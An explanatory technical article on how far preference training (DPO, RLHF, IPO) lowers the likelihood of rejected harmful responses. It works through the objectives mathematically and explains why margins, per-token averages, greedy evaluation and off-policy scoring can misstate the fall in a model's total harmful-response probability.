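# How much preference optimization lowers the likelihood of rejected harmful responses

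## What is the likelihood of a response, and how does preference training change it?

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, a chosen response that a person or another model preferred, and a rejected response. Developers use these methods late in training to make a model more helpful and to make it refuse dangerous requests. In the standard safety example, the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected response is a harmful answer. Training makes the harmful answer less likely relative to the refusal.

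How much preference training lowers the likelihood of a harmful response depends on which likelihood is measured. People use the term for at least three different numbers, and one can fall sharply while another hardly changes.

### From next-token probabilities to nats

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps, as Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, set it out: the probability of the first token given the prompt, times that of the second given the prompt and the first, and so on to the end. For a prompt x and a response y of n tokens,

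$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}).$$

Suppose a model can reply "I can't help with that.", where each word and the full stop is one token. It gives these tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, and gives 0.5 to the marker that ends the response. The product is about 0.10, so the model would produce exactly this reply, and stop there, about one time in ten, even though each token had a probability of at least 0.5.

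Real responses are longer. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 46 tokens per response in Anthropic's public harmlessness comparisons and 234 in Meta's own preference data. If every token had a probability of one half, a 46-token response would have a probability of about 1 in 70 trillion, and a 234-token response about 1 in 3 × 10^70. An ordinary soup recipe also has a tiny probability, so a tiny probability doesn't show that a model avoids a text.

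Numbers like these are awkward to handle, so researchers take the natural logarithm and call the result the log-likelihood. Its unit is the nat. The product turns into a sum, one term per token, and the total is zero or negative, with values nearer zero meaning more likely text. The short refusal above has a log-likelihood of about −2.3 nats, and the two longer responses have −32 and −162. Differences in nats convert to factors:

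- a fall of 0.7 nats halves the probability
- a fall of 2.3 nats divides it by 10
- a fall of 6.9 nats divides it by 1,000
- a fall of 26 nats divides it by about 200 billion.

That last factor is large because it multiplies small changes across 234 tokens. The drop of 26 nats averages 0.11 nats per token, so each token became roughly a tenth less likely.

Measuring a response's log-likelihood requires no sampling. The researcher feeds the model the prompt and the fixed response together and records the probability the model gives to each token of the response, a method called teacher forcing. The pseudocode in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) does this by masking out the prompt, looking up the log-probability of each response token and adding them up. The method works for any text, including text the model would almost never write on its own. The score of the fiftieth token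 assumes the first forty-nine are already written, however unlikely the model was to start that way.

### The order of training

A model is first pretrained to predict the next token of a very large body of text (2 trillion tokens for Llama 2, Meta's open model family of 2023). The pretrained model will continue harmful text about as readily as any other kind.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate responses that people have written or selected. Touvron and colleagues stopped after collecting 27,540 annotated examples, including some in which the annotator wrote both a harmful request and a polite refusal. SFT raises the likelihood of good responses, but its training data contains no bad responses whose likelihood it could directly lower.

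Preference training introduces bad responses into training, and it has two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to score the chosen response in each pair above the rejected one. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training reinforces those with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, with a loss that falls as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

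DPO includes each rejected text in a training batch and uses its log-likelihood as one of the inputs to the loss. In RLHF, the rejected text is used to train the reward model, and the language model may never process it, so any fall in its likelihood is an indirect effect.

Current open pipelines tend to use DPO as the middle stage of training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the same three stages for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program can check whether an answer is right. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a practical reason to keep the DPO stage. Further SFT on the chosen responses alone made the model worse on every task in the evaluation, while DPO on the same data with the rejected responses included made it better, so the gain came from the contrast between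 the two. The data covered general reasoning rather than safety, but the result shows that the rejected responses can provide most of the useful training signal.

The model that enters the preference stage is usually also the reference model, against which developers measure every change in likelihood. SFT has often already taught this model to refuse, so the drop in the likelihood of harmful responses during preference training is only the last part of the drop since pretraining.

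### What a safety pair contains

A preference pair might use the prompt "How can I read my flatmate's messages without her noticing?" The chosen response might be "I can't help with reading someone's private messages. If something is worrying you, it may be better to ask her." The rejected response might begin "Wait until she leaves her phone unlocked on the table, then". The chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies, so training on the pair teaches the model to refuse.

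Many pairs in real safety data don't contrast a safe response with a harmful one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic built the harmlessness half of the dataset now known as HH-RLHF. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke a model into harmful replies and to pick the more harmful of two responses at each step of the conversation. Workers can make this choice even when both responses are fine or both are very harmful. For the Llama 2 safety data, Meta's annotators also recorded whether each response was safe. The preferred response was safe and the other unsafe in only 18% of pairs. Both were safe in 47%, and both unsafe in 35%.

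A later count on public data is lower still. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to filter 92,840 pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, keeping only those with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. That left 10,931 pairs, or 11.8%. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen responses were unsafe, because the label marks the safer of two answers. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, and "rejected" often meant less helpful. A model judge will get some of these wrong, but hardly enough to make such pairs typical of either dataset.

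What "rejected" means also depends on where the responses come from. On-policy pairs are sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy pairs come from some other source. If the model already refuses unsafe prompts, on-policy sampling yields mostly refusals. When Razin and colleagues drew two responses per unsafe prompt from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. In those pairs, the rejected response was just the refusal that scored lower. One off-policy part of the Olmo 3 preference set consists of 125,000 pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected response, so "rejected" there means that the weaker model wrote it.

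A reported fall in rejected log-likelihood is therefore evidence about harmful text only if somebody has checked that the rejected texts were harmful.

### One text, the margin and the harmful total

Suppose the check is done and the rejected text is harmful. Three quantities could still describe what training did to it.

One is the likelihood of that text, word for word. Teacher forcing gives it cheaply and exactly.

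Another measure is the margin, which is the log-likelihood of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, usually stated as a change from the reference model. DPO optimizes this margin.

The remaining one is the harmful-response probability, or harmful total for short: the probability, for one prompt, that the model's response is harmful in any wording. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define it through a judge h that returns 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. It is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that the judge flags:

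$$P_{\text{harm}}(x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, h(y; x).$$

Nobody can compute this sum directly, since the possible responses are far too many. Researchers estimate it by sampling.

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. For one prompt, a model refuses 90% of the time and answers harmfully 10% of the time. The rejected response in the training pair is one specific harmful answer with a probability of one in a billion, so it would take a hundred million equally likely answers to make up the 10%. Here are three things that training might do.

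| What training does | Rejected text | Chosen text | Margin | Harmful total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers that one harmful text and leaves the other harmful texts alone | −26 nats | unchanged | +26 nats | 10% → 9.9999999% |
| Makes every harmful text ten times less likely, while refusals gain | −2.3 nats | +0.1 nats | +2.4 nats | 10% → 1% |
| Lowers both texts of the pair, while other harmful texts gain | −31 nats | −5 nats | +26 nats | 10% → 30% |

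In the first row, the rejected text has become 200 billion times less likely, but the model is in practice as dangerous as before. In the second row, the log-likelihood falls by only 2.3 nats, and the model is ten times safer on this prompt. In general, reducing one text's probability to zero lowers the total probability of harmful responses by at most that text's original probability. That may be a large reduction for a short stock reply, but it is negligible for a 200-token answer.

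The first row is an extreme case. A network uses the same weights for every wording, so making one harmful answer less likely will usually make similar ones less likely too. Only experiments can determine how many answers are affected and by how much.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) encountered the same gap when measuring the probability that a query draws dangerous chemical or biological instructions from a model. In most of their experiments, they scored one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. They point out that this score misses a sentence that names the same two ingredients in the opposite order, which is just as useful to an attacker. To catch such variants, they had to sample many responses per query and count those that contained a telltale keyword, which takes much more computation.

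Ordinary safety benchmarks do not measure the harmful total either. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had a judge rate each model's greedy response, which is produced by taking the most probable token at every step. This is sensible for comparing models over many prompts, but a prompt with a harmful total of 30% can still pass if the greedy response is a refusal. Angell and colleagues tested both greedy and sampled responses. The instruction-tuned Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful greedy response to one of 313 harmful requests (0.3%). After 10,000 samples per request, it had given at least one harmful response to 17.9% of them.

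### Why the margin is not enough

The central question is how far preference training lowers the total likelihood of harmful responses, and the most readily available number is the margin. Hugging Face's widely used DPO software records it throughout training. The software's documentation page, *DPO Trainer*, defines the margin as the change in the gap between the log-likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses, multiplied by β, a setting for the strength of the preference signal. With β at 0.1, a logged margin of 5 means the gap has grown by 50 nats. Anyone who reads the margin as a fall in nats without knowing β can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten, apart from any deeper problems with that reading.

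The margin measures only the difference between the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses. Razin and colleagues note that reducing the loss only requires this difference to grow, so the chosen response can lose probability while training appears to go well, an effect they call likelihood displacement. When both responses lose probability, it has to go to responses outside the pair, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out, but the margin doesn't show which ones.

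*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a run in which GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, was trained on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF. Between epoch 1 and epoch 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the average log-likelihood of the rejected responses fell by 178 nats, from −258.9 to −436.9. The average for the chosen responses fell by 61, from −247.2 to −308.3, so the gap between the two widened by 117 nats. The gap would have widened by the same amount if only the chosen responses had changed, gaining 117, or if only the rejected ones had changed, losing 117.

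Hugging Face's trainer also logs the chosen and rejected log-likelihoods separately, which is enough to distinguish those possibilities. But these logs don't measure the total probability of harmful responses. The data are general preference pairs that the model trained on, and a fall of 178 nats in the average log-likelihood of rejected responses is compatible with almost any change in how often GPT-2 would say something harmful. Measuring that change requires estimating the total probability of harmful responses for both the reference model and the trained model, using the same prompts and the same judge.

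## How far do the training objectives themselves require a rejected response to fall?

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which gives the optimal probability of every possible response. The DPO loss comes from the same solution, but it constrains only how likely the two responses in each pair are relative to each other.

### The optimum of the RLHF objective

RLHF maximizes the average reward of the model's responses, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, write the objective for a prompt x as

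$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability of response y under the model in training, π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the reference model, and r is the reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is an average log-ratio, taken over responses sampled from the first of the two models:

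$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The setting β determines how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence.

To find the maximum, put both terms under one average and divide by −β. The task is now to minimize the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. The second term can move inside the logarithm, where it becomes a factor exp(r/β) on the reference probability. The products π_ref · exp(r/β) don't sum to one, so divide them by their sum, Z(x), and call the result π*. What remains to minimize is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are equal, the best model is π* itself:

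$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

At the optimum, each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. The exponential of a finite number is positive, so any response the reference model could produce keeps a nonzero probability. Two harmful responses with the same reward also keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model.

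Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update, but that in practice an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping the run once the model reaches a chosen divergence. The formula describes the result of fully optimizing over all possible distributions, and a real run may stop well short of that.

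### A worked example

Suppose that, for one prompt, the reference model answers harmfully 30% of the time and refuses 70% of the time. The reward model gives 0 to every harmful answer and 1 to every refusal, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy divides the odds of a harmful answer by e^10, or about 22,000. The odds start at 30 to 70, so the probability of a harmful answer falls to about 2 in 100,000. If the reward gap is only 0.5, the odds are divided by e^5, and the probability falls to about 3 in 1,000.

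| Reward gap | β | Odds of a harmful answer divided by | Harmful total at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.0019% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 148 | 0.29% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 14% |

Only the reward gap divided by β matters, so readers can learn little from a published β unless they also know the scale of the reward model's scores.

In the first row, each harmful answer loses 9.6 nats and each refusal gains 0.36. The gain is small because refusals already had 70% of the probability and can't go above 100%.

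The example assumes a perfect reward model. Suppose instead that the model scores one harmful answer in a hundred as highly as a refusal. Those answers held 0.3% of the reference probability, and at the optimum they hold 0.43%. The harmful total is now more than 200 times as large as in the first row, and almost all of it comes from these misscored answers, so lowering β further wouldn't help.

The formula also doesn't require every rejected response to become less likely. A response's log-likelihood changes by r/β − log Z(x), so it falls only if the reward r is below β log Z(x), which is about 0.96 in the first row. A refusal with a reward of 0.98 would lose to a refusal with a reward of 1 but still gain 0.16 nats. This matters for real safety data because both responses in a pair are often safe.

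### The DPO loss and its gradient

To get from this optimum to DPO, Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The derivation then assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another is σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term with Z(x), which nobody can compute, cancels in r₁ − r₂. The remaining expression contains only likelihoods, and the model in training can replace π*.

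Write Δ_w for the change in the chosen response's log-likelihood since the reference model, and Δ_l for the change in the rejected one's. Their difference, Δ_w − Δ_l, is the margin M. The DPO loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big) = -\log \sigma(\beta M),$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta M)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

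Training moves against the gradient, so the bracketed term pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal weight. The factor σ(−βM) weakens both pushes as the margin grows. With β at 0.1, the factor starts at 0.5, drops to 0.27 at a margin of 10 nats, and is below 0.01 at 50 nats.

So β controls how wide the margin becomes before the updates become small. The factor reaches 1% at a margin of 9 nats if β is 0.5, at 46 nats if β is 0.1, and at 460 nats if β is 0.01. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) describes the same effect step by step, with a larger β making the remaining updates smaller once the model separates a pair well. As in RLHF, a small β lets the model move far from the reference model.

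The DPO loss depends only on the difference between Δ_w and Δ_l, so the likelihoods of both responses can fall while the loss improves. The same is true of several of DPO's successors, which Razin and colleagues cover with one general loss. In *MaPPO*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that on one pair of correct maths answers, DPO lowered the chosen log-likelihood from −14.3 to −121.5 and the rejected one from −43.4 to −443.2.

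The RLHF optimum fixes every response's probability, but the preference loss shares that optimum only if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the data compare responses from across the whole distribution. With enough such comparisons, the data would determine the differences in log-probability between all responses, and because probabilities must sum to one, those differences would determine each response's probability. Real datasets have only one pair for most prompts, and that pair holds a tiny share of the total probability, so the loss barely constrains how the probabilities of the other responses change.

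### Why one-sided labels leave the margin without a limit

Suppose 80% of annotators would prefer the refusal in a given pair. If the data contained many votes on that pair in that proportion, the average loss would be lowest where σ(βM) equals 0.8, which is a margin of about 14 nats when β is 0.1. Widening the margin further would raise the loss on the minority votes by more than it lowered the loss on the majority votes.

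Preference data normally contain only one vote per pair, however, so training treats each pair as if 100% of people preferred the refusal. Because σ(βM) reaches 100% only at an infinite margin, widening the margin always lowers the loss, though by less and less. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of zero, 0.0067 at 50 nats and 0.000045 at 100 nats.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show this for the RLHF optimum. If one response always wins, fitting the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward gap, and the formula then gives the loser a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Multiplication is guaranteed not to produce a zero only when rewards are finite. Their example of an 80% preference shows that votes in a small sample can easily be unanimous. Even with three votes per pair, all three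 would favour the majority's choice about half the time.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues present this as overfitting, and for ordinary preferences about style or helpfulness it clearly is. Safety pairs are a harder case because people may really be unanimous that a refusal is better than working instructions for a poison, and then collecting more votes would not make the target finite. Whether an unlimited push is harmful then depends on which responses gain probability, and the loss doesn't determine that.

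The same one-sided labels do less harm in RLHF. The reward model would need infinite rewards to fit them perfectly, but in practice developers regularize it and it underfits. Its rewards therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

The remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the endless slope with a target. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives the loss for one pair as

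$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(M - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where τ plays the role of β. With τ at 0.1, the target is a margin of 5 nats, and training pushes the two responses back together if they move further apart.

IPO limits the margin between the two likelihoods but doesn't determine how high either one is. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves this with an example in which the data compare only two of three responses. The loss fixes the ratio of those two responses' probabilities, but their total can be close to one or close to zero, with the third response getting the rest, and the KL divergence from the reference model has no upper bound. If the third response is a different harmful answer, a model can minimize the loss perfectly and still give that answer nearly every time.

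An actual DPO run never reaches an infinite margin, because it makes only a few passes over the data, the learning rate declines, and the gradient from well-separated pairs shrinks. How far a rejected response's likelihood falls therefore depends on the length of training and the learning rate as well as the loss, and two runs with the same data and β can produce quite different drops.

### Why the average log-ratio must fall

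Although the DPO loss leaves the individual levels open, there is one average whose direction is certain. Sample responses from the reference model and measure how much the log-likelihood of each has changed in the trained model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, point out that the average change is a KL divergence with a minus sign. The proof only requires turning the fraction upside down:

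$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

KL divergence is positive whenever two distributions differ, so any change to the model's distribution lowers the average log-probability of the reference samples. In the first row of the worked example, 70% of the reference samples are refusals that gain 0.36 nats and 30% are harmful answers that lose 9.6. The average change is −2.6 nats, even though the probabilities still sum to one. The losses can outweigh the gains because a log-probability cannot rise above zero but can fall without limit.

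The KL divergence in this identity averages over the reference model's responses, whereas the one in the RLHF penalty averages over the trained model's. In the example, the trained model almost always refuses, so the harmful answers it has stopped giving add almost nothing to the penalty. The divergence in the penalty is only 0.36 nats, which subtracts 0.036 from the objective at a β of 0.1, while the average reward rises by 0.3. A model can therefore nearly eliminate harmful answers under the RLHF objective with only a small penalty.

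The identity's implications for the chosen responses depend on where those responses came from. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues recommend when no suitable SFT model exists. If this works well, the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference model, so their average log-likelihood should fall during DPO, however good they are. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues found this pattern in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that they trained to summarize Reddit posts. When they ran SFT before DPO, both chosen and rejected responses became less likely during DPO, but without SFT the chosen responses stayed above their starting likelihood.

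The argument is weaker if both responses in each pair are samples from the reference model, because the identity then applies to the two together. The chosen responses, which are the better half of the samples, can gain probability, as the refusals do in the worked example, while the rejected ones lose more. But Razin and colleagues saw chosen one-word answers lose probability even in base models without an SFT stage, so the identity can't be the whole explanation.

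Because of this identity, a fall in the likelihood of rejected responses does not by itself show that a model has become safer. Fine-tuning on cookery would also lower the average log-likelihood of responses sampled from the reference model, provided it changed the model's behaviour on those prompts. If the rejected responses in a dataset are typical reference samples, some fall in their average log-likelihood is a sign that the model has changed. Showing that training has singled out the harmful responses requires a comparison with other texts.

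### Listed texts and sampled texts

DPO and on-policy reinforcement learning also differ in which texts they push down directly. DPO uses teacher forcing to push down each rejected text in its dataset, whether or not the model would ever write it.

The difference is easiest to see when each response is a single token. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. Two tokens' log-probabilities differ by the same amount as their logits. The DPO gradient therefore pushes the rejected logit down with a strength of β σ(−βM), which is 0.05 at the start of training when β is 0.1. The token's own probability doesn't appear in that expression.

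Reinforcement learning trains the model to increase its average reward over its own samples. Without the KL penalty, the gradient for a token's logit is the token's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If a harmful token gets a reward of 0 and a refusal gets 1, the downward push on the harmful token is 0.21 when its probability is 30%, and 0.00001, or about 21,000 times weaker, when its probability is 1 in 100,000. DPO's push would be the same in both cases. Learning rates differ between the methods, so their pushes can be compared in how they depend on probability but not in absolute size.

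The contrast is at least as strong for longer responses. In Ren and Sutherland's decomposition, DPO pushes down a rejected token's logit in proportion to one minus the token's probability, so the push is nearly at full strength on the tokens the model was least likely to write. Off-policy rejected responses, which people or other models wrote, tend to contain many such tokens. Pushing them down also moves the freed probability to the output that was already most likely, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect.

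On-policy training rarely samples a low-probability response. A response with probability p appears at least once in K independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, an expression that *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses to study how reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's reasoning. If a harmful response has a probability of 1 in 100,000, 64 samples have about a 1 in 1,600 chance of including it, and 10,000 samples have about a 1 in 10 chance.

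Training can lower a text's likelihood even if that text is never sampled. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) derives the change in any token's log-probability as an average over sampled responses, each weighted by its reward and by how similarly the network internally processes that response and the text containing the token. If the model answers harmfully 30% of the time, sixteen samples will almost certainly include some harmful answers, and penalizing those should lower the likelihood of similar ones too. Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce the total probability of harmful responses even though any particular one is far too improbable to be sampled twice.

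That mechanism weakens as harmful answers become rarer. At the optimum of the worked example, the total probability of a harmful answer is 2 in 100,000, so 64 samples per prompt would include one for only about one prompt in 800. Reinforcement learning would therefore have almost no harmful examples to learn from as it neared its optimum. DPO on on-policy pairs has the same problem, because a harmful answer that the model rarely samples will rarely become a rejected response. To keep training against rare harmful answers, developers have to add them to the pairs from another source or find prompts that make them common enough to sample.

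## Which measurement choices change the size of the fall?

A study can report the same change in the log-likelihood of a 200-token response as a fall of 26 nats in total or 0.13 nats per token.

### Whole responses or single tokens

The total measures how likely the model is to write exactly this text. The per-token average measures how much the model's predictions changed across the text, and is better for comparing texts of different lengths.

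Length strongly affects summed log-likelihoods in safety data, because refusals tend to be short and harmful instructions long. Suppose training makes every token of both responses 10% less likely, a loss of 0.105 nats each. A refusal of 20 tokens loses 2.1 nats and a harmful answer of 200 tokens loses 21. The margin between them grows by 19 nats, but this gain is spurious because the loss per token is the same for both. Per-token averages don't show it.

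Razin and colleagues found a similar problem with a score for how similarly a model processes the two responses in a pair. The score tended to be higher when the rejected response was longer, so they used a length-normalized version to filter their safety data.

Dividing by length can hide a large fall at a single token. If the first token of a harmful answer falls by 20 nats and the rest don't change, the average fall is 0.1 nats per token for a 200-token answer and 0.02 for a 1,000-token answer. In both cases the model has almost stopped starting answers with that token. A fall of 0.1 nats at each of 200 tokens would also average 0.1, so token-by-token measurements are needed to distinguish it from a 20-nat fall at the first token.

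Some methods use both whole-response and per-token log-likelihood. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) introduces Gate-DPO, a DPO variant that weakens the push on rejected responses that are already improbable. The paper reports changes in whole-response log-likelihood, but one version of the method decides when to weaken the push by using the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the exponential of the average per-token log-likelihood. The default threshold of 0.10 corresponds to −2.3 nats per token, or −46 nats for a 20-token response and −460 for a 200-token one. Another version uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, because an average can hide a few very unlikely tokens. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also uses the per-token average to weight rejected responses, in models that take images as well as text.

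### Averages of logs and averages of probabilities

The mean log-likelihood of harmful answers can fall sharply while their total probability falls much less or even rises. Suppose two harmful answers to a prompt are equally likely, and training lowers one by 50 nats and leaves the other unchanged. Their mean log-likelihood falls by 25 nats, which lowers their geometric mean probability by a factor of about 72 billion, but their total probability only halves. If the second answer instead gains 1 nat, the mean still falls by 24.5 nats, but the total probability rises by 36%.

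Averaging log-probabilities gives a different result from averaging probabilities because a mean of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean, which a single tiny probability can pull close to zero. Harm depends on the sum of the probabilities, and the largest term dominates that sum.

Averaging over a dataset has a similar effect. If 25 of 500 rejected responses fall by 400 nats and the other 475 don't change, the mean fall is 20 nats and the median is zero.

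The term "average log-probability" can mislead, because the average may be over examples rather than tokens. Ren and Sutherland plot an "average log-probability" that is mostly below −100 for ordinary responses. They average over 500 examples, and each example's value is presumably a total over its tokens, since a per-token average of −100 would make the typical token practically impossible.

When a study converts margins into another quantity, the result can depend on whether it averages before or after converting. With β at 0.1, the factor that scales DPO's updates is 0.5 for a pair with a margin of zero and 0.000045 for a pair with a margin of 100 nats, so the mean factor is 0.25. Averaging the margins first gives 50 nats and a factor of 0.0067, which would make it look, wrongly, as if training had nearly stopped. Mouiche and Bahi therefore calculate the factor for each held-out pair before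 averaging.

### Whose text the researcher scores

The log-likelihood of off-policy text can fall a long way without any change that a user would notice. For example, a harmful answer written by a person might have a log-likelihood of −240 nats before training and −340 after. That is a fall of 100 nats, but even before training the model would have produced the answer only about once in 10^104 attempts. A short harmful reply that the model gives 2% of the time before training and 0.2% after falls by only 2.3 nats, yet someone who asks 1,000 times will see it about 2 times instead of 20.

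Such large falls are possible because log-probabilities have no floor. They can still be informative if many human-written harmful answers fall by more than comparable harmless texts, but checking this requires a control. Mouiche and Bahi also scored unrelated text, including answers to other prompts and shuffled words. After standard DPO on Pythia-410M, the rejected responses had lost an average of 26.35 nats and the unrelated texts 27.55. These are totals, so differences in length may explain part of the pattern, but a reader who saw only the first number would think training had lowered the likelihood of rejected responses more selectively than it did.

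The fall in likelihood can be measured on the training pairs or on held-out pairs, which test whether the change extends beyond the training data. The two measurements can differ widely after several passes over a small dataset, so a fall on training pairs alone is weak evidence of a fall on new prompts.

When the scored texts are sampled from a model, the choice of model determines whether their log-likelihood rises or falls on average. It falls for samples from the reference model, as the KL identity showed, and rises for samples from the trained model, because their average log-ratio is the KL divergence in the other direction. To measure how much the likelihood of harmful text falls, a researcher can sample harmful answers from the reference model and score them under both models.

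Ren and Sutherland also track a string built by taking the current model's most likely token at each position, given the true preceding tokens of the chosen response. This string could be mistaken for a sample, but it can change at every checkpoint, and the model might never write it from start to finish. Its score can't be lower than the chosen response's, because it uses the maximum at every position. A rising score therefore shows that next-token predictions have become more confident, but not that any fixed response has become more likely.

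### The starting point

Suppose the total probability of harmful responses to a prompt is 60% in the pretrained model, 5% after SFT and 1% after preference training. The fall from the pretrained model is a factor of 60, or 4.1 nats, but this includes the effect of SFT. Preference training alone accounts for the fall from 5% to 1%, which is a factor of 5, or 1.6 nats.

The fall can also be larger because the rejected responses start out more likely. Ren and Sutherland tested a form of SFT that trains on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected ones would be more likely when DPO began. Suppose ordinary SFT leaves a rejected response at −200 nats and DPO lowers it to −230, while the extended SFT leaves it at −150 and DPO lowers it to −210. The fall is 60 nats in the second run and 30 in the first, but the rejected response ends up 20 nats more likely in the second.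 Reporting the log-likelihoods before and after training would keep readers from mistaking a larger fall for a lower final likelihood.

A text's starting log-likelihood also limits how much it can gain. On a prompt that a model already refuses 74.4% of the time, the total log probability of refusals can rise by at most 0.3 nats. A particular refusal can gain much more if the model rarely used that wording. When Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT on responses that other models had written, the preferred responses gained 54.6 nats on average. Since no log-likelihood can exceed zero, those responses must have averaged −54.6 nats or lower at the start.

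### Scoring fixed texts or sampling new ones

Razin and colleagues measured both the log-likelihood of preferred responses and the refusal rate of sampled ones. In one experiment, they trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on the 5% of pairs that their length-normalized score ranked as most distinct. The log-likelihood of the preferred responses fell by 45.7 nats in Gemma and 27.7 in Llama, but both models refused more often than before. Refusals in other wordings must have gained probability, which can't be measured by scoring only the original texts.

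Sampling counts harmful responses however they are worded, but it can easily miss rare ones. If a model gives no harmful response in 440 independent samples, a researcher can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.7%. If the rate started at 30%, this demonstrates a fall of at least 3.8 nats. The same result in 10,000 samples would demonstrate a fall of at least 6.9 nats. Special estimators for rare outputs can measure larger falls, but ordinary sampling will never confirm a fall of 100 nats.

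The sampling temperature also changes the result. A temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so values below 1 favour the most likely tokens. Suppose the first token decides whether the model complies, and training lowers the probability of complying from 30% to 10%.

| Temperature | Before training | After training | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|
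| 1 | 30% | 10% | factor of 3 |
| 0.7 | 23% | 4.2% | factor of 5.5 |
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 0% | none |

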